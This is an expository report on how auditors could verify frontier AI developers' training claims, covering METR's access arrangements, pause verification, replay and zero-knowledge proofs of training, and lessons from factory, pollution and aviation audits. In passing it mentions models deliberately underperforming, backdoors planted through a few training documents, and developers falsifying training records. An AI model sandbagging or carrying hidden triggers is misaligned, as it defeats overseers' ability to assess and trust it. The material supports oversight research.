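Two of these assurances concern what is "known", so they could be true even if contrary evidence existed somewhere in the company. Interviews are good evidence of what people knew, but much weaker evidence about training pressure. Redwood Research's review doesn't name GPT-5.1-Codex-Max among the affected models, so the accidental grading gives no direct reason to think OpenAI's assurance about that model was wrong. But before the scan, OpenAI could have given the same assurance about GPT-5.4 Thinking just as sincerely.

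METR had some evidence of its own, though it described this evidence as weak. It read the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none, and its results roughly matched expectations. The checklist probably still helped, because a written answer to a precise question is much easier to refute than a vague assurance about responsible training, and someone at the company has to consider whether to give it.

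### Wider access in 2026

METR extended the approach in early 2026 to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to the raw reasoning of its most capable internal models and non-public information about those models' abilities, use and monitoring. The companies could not veto the final report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves, or withdraw partway through without METR announcing it. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

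The June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used updated answers to key claims from the same questionnaire. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Among the practices METR listed as reassuring was that OpenAI refrained from training against the chain of thought. An auditor could not give an opinion on that practice from questionnaire answers alone, especially after the accidental breaches.

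Later in the year, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

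The deeper access also left METR free to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither exercise audited training practices, but the same kind of access could support such an audit.

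Anthropic has also given six METR researchers employee-level access. One security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people could not audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents such as incident reports and training-run records. That is a fair objection to a general audit, but six people with access to the code and stored requests would probably be plenty to check a single claim about graders. Other evaluators get much less access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. An auditor of training practices with four days would struggle to do more than interview staff and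 read policies.

### What would confirm a pause

A developer's pause can be hard to define. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, describes how OpenAI took an internal model offline while it built new safeguards. This stopped use of the model, but not necessarily training. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning, but it may have continued the rest. An auditor has to establish which runs stopped, whether the pause covered evaluations and generating training data, and what exceptions the company allowed.

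Suppose a developer claims that it paused reinforcement learning on its most capable model for 14 days, and that the run had been using 20,000 of the company's 100,000 chips. The auditor could test the claim as follows:

1. Find the run in the cluster schedule and check that no job belonging to it held chips during the 14 days.
2. Compare the last checkpoint before the pause with the one that the run loaded afterwards. The hashes should match, and the count of training steps should continue from the same number.
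3. Account for the chips. The pause freed 20,000 × 24 × 14 = 6.72 million chip-hours, and the schedule should show where they went.
4. Read the plans that the developer wrote before the announcement, to see whether the run was due to continue during those days at all.

The second check shows that the named run did not advance, but staff could still have copied the last checkpoint and continued training the copy under another name. Auditors are most likely to catch this with the third check, because training the copy at the original scale would need a similar number of chips. A small experiment on the copy would be much harder to find. Electricity records help only if the developer says that the freed chips stood idle.

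The fourth check is whether the developer paused work it had planned to do. A run might have stopped anyway for maintenance or because the team was waiting for new data, and every log would still support the claim. A generalist can compare the plans with the announcement and trace most of the chip-hours, but a specialist should examine the large jobs that took over the chips.

### Testimony from staff

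Staff can tell an auditor things that no file contains, such as which rules people routinely ignored or who asked for an exception. If one engineer remembers a grader that read whole transcripts, the auditor has good reason to doubt the claim and a specific place to look, but even twenty engineers who remember no such grader can't confirm the claim.

If the developer chooses whom the auditor interviews, the auditor may meet the people who know the official policy best. The auditor should therefore take some names from the records, such as whoever changed the grading code during the run, and interview them without a manager present. The auditor should ask what each person did and saw, and then ask to see the relevant file. When somebody repeats what a colleague said, the auditor needs to speak to the colleague.

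Former employees may speak more freely. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and said publicly that the companies building the technology weren't nearly careful enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his statement at length and treats it as further proof of deep problems at the company. The quoted statement gives an auditor reason to examine OpenAI's reports more closely, but it does not identify a training run or a rule that somebody broke.

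Someone in Robinson's position could help much more with specific questions, such as who supplied each statement about training in a safety report, what evidence came with it, and whether anyone asked for a change in the wording. The auditor could then look for the messages and drafts. Former staff may be bound by confidentiality agreements, and their information goes out of date. They may also hold a grudge, while current staff may own shares or fear for their jobs. Their testimony can still be useful, but an auditor should try to confirm it with records that the witness didn't create.

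## Replays, cryptographic proofs and hardware records

Interviews, approvals and logs give an auditor somebody's account of a computation. Other methods check the computation itself by repeating part of it, attaching a mathematical proof to it, or recording what the chips do during it. A developer has far more computing power than any auditor, so these methods are practical only if checking a run takes much less computing power than carrying it out.

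### Why a weak checker can verify a strong party's work

Some results take a lot of computation to produce but little to check. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier checks the work of a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The prover commits to an answer. The verifier then asks random questions about it, and a prover with a false answer is likely to get at least one of them wrong.

Matrix multiplication is a good example because it makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover reports that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50.

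To test C without redoing the multiplication, the verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, say (1, 1). Multiplying B by this list gives (11, 15), and multiplying A by that result gives (41, 93). Multiplying the reported C by (1, 1) gives (41, 94), so C must be wrong. If the verifier had picked (1, 0), both calculations would have given (19, 43) and the test would have missed the error. But a wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so 20 rounds with fresh random lists miss an error less than once in a million.

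With matrices this small, the test saves the verifier no work. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take about 1 billion. The verifier can run the test, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, without understanding what the matrices are for.

Freivalds's test assumes exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that the verifier instead recompute randomly chosen entries of the product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 will almost certainly include one of them. If only one entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 product is wrong, the chance of sampling it is about 0.03%, though Freivalds's test would still catch it.

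### Replaying part of a run

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them.
2. The auditor chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints.
3. For each one, the auditor loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training on the recorded data.
4. The auditor compares the result with the later checkpoint, allowing for small differences caused by rounding.

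The auditor needs access to the weights and data, and machines that can train the model for a short stretch. Researchers showed that some early proofs of this kind could be forged with less computation than honest training takes. Newer versions make the developer commit to its records, usually by handing over a hash of them all, before the auditor draws the intervals to check.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combined replays with a check of the training log that takes less computation. The software compared statistics from each training step with those from the verifier's own run. The tests covered 2,700 runs of very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some runs were complete fabrications that copied statistics from genuine training. The replays caught these, but none of the statistical detectors could tell them from honest runs.

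The replays took under 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier had to train a model for comparison. That is practical for tiny models but impractical for large ones.

### The chance of catching a falsified segment

Suppose a run has *N* segments, the developer falsified *m* of them, and the auditor replays *k* at random. The chance that the auditor replays at least one falsified segment is

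1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, use this formula for a run of 200 steps, of which the auditor replays 10. If 5 steps are false, the first draw misses them with probability 195/200, the second with 194/199, and so on down to 186/191 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives a 77.2% chance of missing all five, so the auditor has a 22.8% chance of catching the developer.

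| Falsified segments, out of 200 | Chance of detection with 10 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 190 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 90 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 51 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 5 |

As with data files, sampling exposes widespread falsification but would probably miss a single altered segment. If the developer trained honestly from the altered weights onwards, every later segment will replay correctly, so the auditor will detect the falsification only if the sample includes the altered segment. Each segment must also start from the state in which the previous one ended. *OVIG* (2026) uses the sealed state at the end of each interval as the start of the next, so the developer can't swap in other weights between them.

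An auditor could try to improve the odds by replaying the segments that look most suspicious. Xia, Xu and Wang tested this on a model with 7 billion weights, ranking the steps by sudden changes in prediction error and by how far the weights moved. The most suspicious 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 in which the researchers had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update.

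On a smaller model, concentrating on suspicious steps cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. The researchers also set the number of replays using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't have. It seems safer to draw most segments at random, unless the auditor suspects a particular kind of cheating.

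### Checking the data without repeating the training

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a less compute-intensive way to check claims about training data. Their method, proof-of-training-data, relies on a model temporarily overfitting to the text it has just been trained on, which makes it unusually good at predicting that text. The developer provides the model's checkpoints and a list of the training data in the order it was used. The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data that the developer says came just before it. This takes far less computation than training the model, because the verifier only has to run it on some text.

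The method works well for confirming that the listed data was used in training, but it can't reliably show that no other data was. The model can overfit to the listed text in the expected order even if the developer added other data. Liu and Sharma (2026) found that the method couldn't reliably detect added data when they compared it with their own in *Training Witnesses*. Small additions can matter, since a few documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers.

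Liu and Sharma's alternative is a signed record of the entire run. For every update, their software stores hashes of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check whether they give the same result. An auditor can later check the record on an ordinary processor, reading it in pieces, and look up whether a given text was in the training data. For the *Gazette*, this lookup would find exact copies of articles but not reworded ones.

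In their tests, the system almost always caught changes to the data large enough to plant a backdoor, but those changes were spread evenly over the run. If a developer packed undeclared data into only five of the recorded updates, a random repeat would have about a 5% chance of landing on one of them.

Liu and Sharma's bigger assumption is that the developer can't alter or imitate the software that signs the record, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. They disguise the program's code to make tampering difficult, which is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee. They also describe a version with stronger cryptography, but it would be slower.

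### Replays that match exactly

Rounding is a problem for replays because it makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from one chip model to another. Over thousands of training steps, these differences can add up to noticeably different weights.

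An auditor who repeats the training can accept small differences, as proof-of-learning does, but somebody must then decide how much is too much, and a dishonest developer can exploit the margin. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed controlling the rounding so that the auditor gets exactly the same weights as the developer. They called the approach "optimistic" because people accept the result unless an auditor finds a mismatch. With exact matching, a generalist can compare the results by checking whether two hashes are the same.

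Xia and colleagues achieve exact matches by giving the auditor the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. They replayed 2,100 steps from fine-tuning runs on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched to the last bit. To save memory, these runs used the common method of training only a small set of added weights. In another test, they planted three falsifications in a run of 100 steps and drew ten steps to check. The checker accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the planted falsification was a report that the weights hadn't changed.

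The researchers could do this only because the checkpoints contained more than the weights. A replay also needs the optimiser's running averages (which determine the size of each adjustment), the state of the random number generator and the exact position in the data. A developer that didn't save these can't recreate them afterwards, so the auditor and developer usually have to agree on a replay before the run begins.

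Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and made the results identical on different kinds of hardware. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 chips. Its software makes every machine add numbers in the same order and round them the same way. It also keeps the data in the same order however many chips share the work. Anyone can repeat a step on a single Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and compare the hash with the published one.

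Going by the run's typical step time, replaying one step would take roughly 20 minutes on a single H100, and much longer on a laptop. All 80,957 steps would take one H100 over three and a half years. Gensyn therefore wants many independent people to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. This would catch a single falsified segment if enough people took part and somebody kept track of which steps they had checked.

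Making training exactly replayable on any hardware made it about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, because chips are fastest when they can add numbers in any order. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained its model on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and the model scored lower on standard tests. A leading developer is unlikely to accept such a slowdown. Exact replays on matching hardware slow training much less, but the auditor then needs access to the same kind of machines, which may belong to the developer.

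### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replays require the developer to show the auditor its weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the developer prove a statement about secret numbers without revealing them:

1. The developer publishes hashes of its data, its starting weights and the training procedure.
2. Software translates each training step into a very long list of equations.
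3. The developer uses the secret numbers to produce a short proof that they satisfy the equations and match the hashes.
4. The auditor runs a small program that accepts or rejects the proof.

If the cryptography is sound, the auditor's program has only a negligible chance of accepting a proof of a false statement. This is the most attractive use of the weak-checker principle, because the auditor needs neither the secrets nor a large computer. But the developer must do a huge amount of extra work to produce the proof.

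*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes training as much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model. The early systems therefore handled small models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues worked with logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A year later, a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition model. At that speed, proving a run with as many steps as Gensyn's would take about 2.3 years, even though Kaizen's model is far smaller than Gensyn's. VeriLoRA, a more recent system, can prove a fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds, so a thousand steps would take nearly three days.

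The survey also describes ZkAudit, which could be especially useful for data claims. The developer first proves that its hidden dataset produced its hidden weights. An auditor can then request a calculation on the data, with a proof that the result is correct. In principle, the auditor could learn how many *Gazette* articles the dataset contains without seeing any of it.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove only how well its finished weights predict some test texts. The developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the texts. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and checking took less than half a second. Although the paper's title uses the term "proof of training", the proof doesn't show how the developer produced the weights. A developer could pass with a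 model bought from someone else, and an auditor who relied on the title would wrongly report that the developer had trained it.

Proofs like these also use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so they apply to a close approximation of what the chips computed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim to prove the actual computation, including its rounding. In their design, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results throughout the run, and the auditor picks random steps for the developer to prove. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. They cite Baker and colleagues' estimate that existing proof methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

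Nobody has built the system, and the proposal lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights, was computed correctly for a model with at least a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has done this, although they also describe VeriLoRA and an earlier system as having done it for larger models. They may mean that nobody has done it with a proof that includes the chips' actual rounding. They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning, or runs spread over several data centres.

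### Records from chips and networks

All the evidence discussed so far comes from the developer. A skilled developer could prepare consistent records for a run that never took place, while using its chips for something else. To rule this out, the auditor needs a record of what the machines actually did.

One possible source of records is the chip itself. In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key, installed by its manufacturer, to sign a statement about the software it is running. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. Some of the necessary features are already common because they protect against hackers. With further development, chips could also keep signed logs of the work they do. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the clearest view of how chips are used. But it requires trust in the manufacturer and its suppliers, and existing chips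 that aren't secure enough might have to be replaced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that developing and installing chips designed for verification would take six to ten years.

In a large run, thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results. An auditor can add a network tap to existing machines to copy or hash this traffic as it passes. Later, the developer repeats a step and the auditor checks that it produces the same traffic. The tap gives the auditor an independent record, but it can't capture traffic between chips in the same server, and nobody has a standard way to match the recorded traffic with the numbers in the model. The repeated step must also match exactly, so rounding is a problem here too.

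Power sensors could also help with compute accounting, which checks whether the declared work explains a site's total activity. Baker and colleagues would combine such readings with replays on a small, physically secured cluster that both sides trust. They conclude that evaders could probably get around chip-based and network-based checks until the technology improves. This fits the earlier forecast that the highest assurance level is not yet achievable.

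### Where the methods stand in 2026

| Method | What the auditor relies on | Extra cost for the developer | Largest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay on matching hardware (Xia and colleagues) | Access to the weights and data; the same chips and software | 13–50% more training time for a 7-billion model | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning only |
| Replay on any hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | Gensyn's software | About five times the training time | 1.6 billion weights, full pre-training |
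| Signed record with random repeats (Liu and Sharma) | A program on the developer's machines that it can't alter | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (VeriLoRA) | The cryptography; the translation into whole numbers | About 250 seconds per step | 13 billion weights, one fine-tuning step |
| Zero-knowledge proof with network taps (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | The cryptography; the taps | 2–10%, by estimate | None |

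The costs aren't directly comparable, because the models, hardware and amounts of training differ. DeepSeek-V3 is dozens of times larger than the largest models in the table, and only Gensyn's was pre-trained from scratch with every step open to checking.

### What a valid proof establishes

Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly, and a developer used it to prove that a certain dataset and procedure produced a certain set of weights. An auditor could then compare the hash of those weights with the hash of the model that customers use. Unlike matching file hashes, the proof would show that the run used the data. If the auditor searched that dataset and found no *Gazette* articles, the developer couldn't have trained on exact copies of them in that run.

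Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also include a running total of computation (in FLOP) in each step's proof, so that the run couldn't exceed a limit the developer declared in advance.

But a proof that the computation was correct would be just as valid for pirated books as for licensed ones, so the auditor would still need to see the contracts. The proof also covers only the run that the developer submitted. In *SciCheck*, for example, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately let scientists do any number of unrecorded experiments before submitting a run. To rule out another large run, an auditor needs compute accounting, or monitoring of all the developer's chips.

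A proof also doesn't show that the procedure was sensible. The discarded Apertus run, with its excessive learning rate and missing text, would have passed a perfect proof because the machines ran the scripts exactly as written. A proof would likewise confirm that a run followed its grading code, even if that code accidentally showed the graders the model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues raise a similar concern that a developer can verifiably obey a technical regulation that doesn't achieve its purpose.

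Xia and colleagues state that a successful replay audit shows only that the intervals the auditor sampled agree with the sealed records. It doesn't establish whether the rest of the run was correct, how much computing the provider paid for, or whether the model is any good.

### Does the need for expertise disappear?

There is a fairly strong case that these tools could replace expertise in the check itself. A generalist can receive a sealed hash before the audit, draw random segments, watch the replay and compare the results. With a zero-knowledge proof, the generalist only has to run a program that returns yes or no. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the same public program would work for any model it covers, so the field's few specialists could examine it once and many auditors could then use it.

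The opposing argument is that the hard judgements are now made in designing the program. Somebody has to decide which items to seal, translate the training into equations and confirm that the statement being proved is the one the developer made in public. An earlier version of Xia and colleagues' checker accepted two forged records that the current version rejects. A generalist who ran the earlier version on those records would have reached the wrong answer despite following every instruction correctly. Xia and colleagues also found that a provider could swap the original model unnoticed if just one item was left out of the sealed records.

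The people who build the tools may not be independent either. Gensyn describes its library for reproducible arithmetic as proprietary. A mistake in the library would affect both the training and the replay, so the hashes would still match. An auditor would want someone outside the company to inspect the library, or to write another one that gives the same results.

Specialists also have to investigate when a replay doesn't match, because the cause could be fraud, a faulty chip or a software update that nobody mentioned. Chips occasionally make silent errors, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing these errors from cheating as an unsolved problem. A generalist can report the mismatch but probably can't explain it, and calling it fraud could be a serious mistake.

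The second argument seems stronger, although the first still holds. These tools would reduce how many specialists each audit needs, but every audit would depend on the few who designed, installed and certified the tools. An error by one of them could affect every developer that uses the same checker, whereas a careless auditor usually affects only one audit. The tools aren't ready yet for the largest models, so an auditor today would still need specialists to read the code and records directly.

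## Evidence on whether auditors' expertise changes what they find

No published study appears to have given the same training run to auditors with different levels of expertise and compared what they found. Some checks on a training run seem to need a specialist, but this is inferred from what the checks involve. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for what AI evaluators should disclose about their work, states that expertise directly affects how well auditors can assess a system. It offers this as a reason to publish auditors' qualifications rather than as a measured effect.

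The closest evidence from AI concerns research records. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them with hidden flaws that changed the main conclusion. Twenty-five auditors with varying experience of machine learning had 90 minutes of working time for each experiment they examined, with its full record and two AI-written audits. If one rating of a sabotaged experiment is compared with one rating of an honest experiment, the sabotaged experiment is rated more suspicious about 59% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The auditors fully identified a flaw in only 17% of the cases where they had the chance.

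Auditors' self-reported experience had no clear link to their performance, though such a small sample could easily have missed a real effect. Taking the better of two auditors' diagnoses for each flaw had a clearer effect, raising the average score from 22% to 34% (partial diagnoses earned half marks). In practice, though, someone would have to recognise which diagnosis was better.

This test was unusually hard because the saboteur was an expert who already knew the honest result, and 90 minutes is very short for an audit. The results suggest that an auditor with some expertise and full access can still miss deliberate deception. They provide little evidence about whether an auditor could catch an honest mistake or confirm a number of chip-hours.

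### Training and experience in factory audits

There is much more data on factories. Many brands pay auditors to check whether their suppliers obey rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The paper compared audits of the same factory by different teams, adjusting for factors such as the year and the number of previous audits.

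The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability rather than at random, and made sure each team had someone qualified to lead it. None of this depended on how bad the factory was, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Difference between the audits | Change in violations recorded |
| --- | --- |
| One more course in auditing skills for the best-trained member | 0.14 more (2%) |
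| Longest-serving member has five years at the company instead of one | Roughly 20% more, calculated from the study's rounded coefficients |
| At least one member has a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| Somebody on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| Team is all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more (6%) |
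| Team includes men and women, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |

Specific training therefore had a clearer effect than general education. The courses taught skills such as interpreting national labour law and spotting a manipulated payroll. Each additional year of experience helped less than the one before, and by the same rounded coefficients the benefit ran out after about nine years. Who paid for the audit made about as much difference as four training courses.

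The study's main weakness is that it counts the violations auditors recorded, not those that existed. A well-trained auditor may notice more violations, or may only be more willing to record them. Short and colleagues point out that experienced inspectors sometimes decline to cite a violation they consider minor, so a lower count could reflect better judgement. Without an independent record of conditions in each factory, the counts can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

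Nearly all the auditors had a bachelor's degree and all worked for a company that specialised in such audits, so the study compares more and less experienced factory auditors. It doesn't show how somebody who knew nothing about factories would have performed. The auditors also marked each item on a common list as a violation or not, and the researchers kept only items that auditors interpret the same way everywhere.

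The findings should apply best to parts of a training-run audit that use a similar list, such as checking whether each data file has a dated screening record. For that work, a few courses on schedulers and storage logs might help a generalist more than another degree would. The study gives no reason to think such courses would prepare anyone to judge training code.

### Specialists in financial audits

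Financial auditors have long faced the same staffing problem, because they often have to check estimates they couldn't produce themselves. In *Auditors' Use of In-House Specialists*, Zimmerman, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues analyzed inspection data from 2006 to 2018 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors in the United States. They found that inspectors identified more faults in the auditors' work when the auditors used specialists more, but the audited companies were no more or less likely to have to correct their accounts later.

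Auditors use specialists more for large companies and complicated estimates, where there is more to get wrong, so the evidence doesn't show that specialists make audits worse. The lack of a link between using specialists and corrected accounts could mean that specialists made no difference, or that they brought difficult audits up to the standard of easier ones.

The working paper *Auditor-Employed Tax Experts and Audit Quality*, by Zimmerman, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, reports that tax experts accounted for 5% of audit hours on average. Audits with more involvement from these experts identified more serious weaknesses in companies' tax controls, but the companies also corrected their tax figures more often. The researchers conclude that experts help auditors detect weak controls but do not eliminate the risk of error.

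Auditors also reported fewer serious weaknesses when the experts joined early than when they joined late, and later corrections were no more common. The researchers take this as a sign that early coordination makes experts more useful, although the lower number could also mean that the auditors missed some weaknesses.

Other research is similarly mixed. Hux's (2017) literature review, *Use of specialists on audit engagements*, found that studies had sometimes, but not always, linked specialists to better audits. Griffith (2019) offers one explanation in *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values*, a study of audits of assets whose value has to be estimated. She found that auditors tended to make the specialists' work fit their own view, and concluded that auditors used specialists to create "comfort, but not insight".

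The task also limits how much a specialist can add. In *Are Fraud Specialists Relatively More Effective than Auditors at Modifying Audit Programs*, an experiment on planning a revenue audit, fraud specialists chose about as many procedures from a standard list as ordinary auditors did. That isn't surprising, since someone choosing from a ready-made list has little chance to use knowledge that didn't go into making it.

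Training-run audits could easily have the same problems. A lead auditor who has already decided that a compute figure is sound may treat a specialist's doubts about utilisation as a matter of wording in the report. The tax result fits the earlier example of the screening test, where the auditor needed a specialist at the start to define "screened". But financial auditors and their specialists work with established accounting standards and can compare thousands of similar companies. An AI specialist has neither, so both the benefit of bringing one in and the lead auditor's difficulty in judging the specialist's work could be greater than these studies suggest.

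### What changed the reports in Gujarat

An auditor can also find a problem and not report it, or avoid looking for it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire an auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution. Each four-person audit team had to have degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and the usual fee was too low to cover the required measurements.

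The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly selected about half for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants paid.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a few weeks and without warning the plant.
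- In the second year, auditors whose figures were closer to these repeat measurements earned more.

The researchers also repeated measurements at some of the plants that had kept the old arrangement. Auditors there had reported 93% of readings for particles in boiler smoke as within the legal limit, but only 41% of the repeat measurements were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors had made up figures that would not attract attention.

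Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points under the old arrangement and about 5 points under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. Better auditors moving into the reformed group therefore can't explain the change. Comparing these firms' readings with the repeat measurements showed a difference in the same direction, but it was less certain because far fewer plants had both a reading and a repeat measurement.

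The trial introduced all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group at the start of the second year, when payment for accuracy began. This suggests that the payments had a separate effect, although the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the payments.

The trial didn't vary the auditors' skill either, so we can't use it to judge whether incentives matter more than expertise. It shows that qualified people may produce worthless reports when their income depends on the company they are checking. An AI developer that picks and pays its own auditor creates a similar conflict of interest, even if the auditor is an excellent machine-learning engineer.

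The remedies are harder to transfer to frontier AI. The researchers could assign auditors at random in Gujarat because it had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas frontier AI has only a few developers and a small pool of experts. A central fund would be easier to copy than random assignment, since it requires only a rule about who pays.

Repeating the measurements is even harder. Someone can retest a chimney two weeks later, but a finished training run may leave only its records. A second auditor could still draw a new sample from the same logs, or replay a segment if the developer saved everything needed to do so. Whoever repeats the check must also be technically competent. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did this work, so the scheme needed more technical expertise in total, even though the auditors' own qualifications didn't change.

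### Two failures of certification

French authorities established in 2010 that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had made breast implants from industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards, according to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. PIP had appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, as EU law required. TÜV announced its visits in advance and did not test the implants or read PIP's business records.

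Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone, according to Brick Court Chambers' summary of the case. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to act if it received evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

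The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, allows manufacturers' employees to do some of the certification work on its behalf. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated it was too high.

Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened, concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about the software and was too little involved to assess Boeing's certification work independently.

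According to a 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

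| Possible gap | PIP | Boeing 737 MAX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Testing the silicone needed a laboratory, but comparing invoices with the approved material did not | Boeing's engineers had the expertise; FAA staff lacked important facts about MCAS |
| Access | TÜV could have made unannounced visits, but didn't | The FAA could demand information, but depended on Boeing to point out what mattered |
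| Mandate | The main gap, since TÜV had no general duty to look at implants or invoices | The FAA had a mandate and delegated much of the work |
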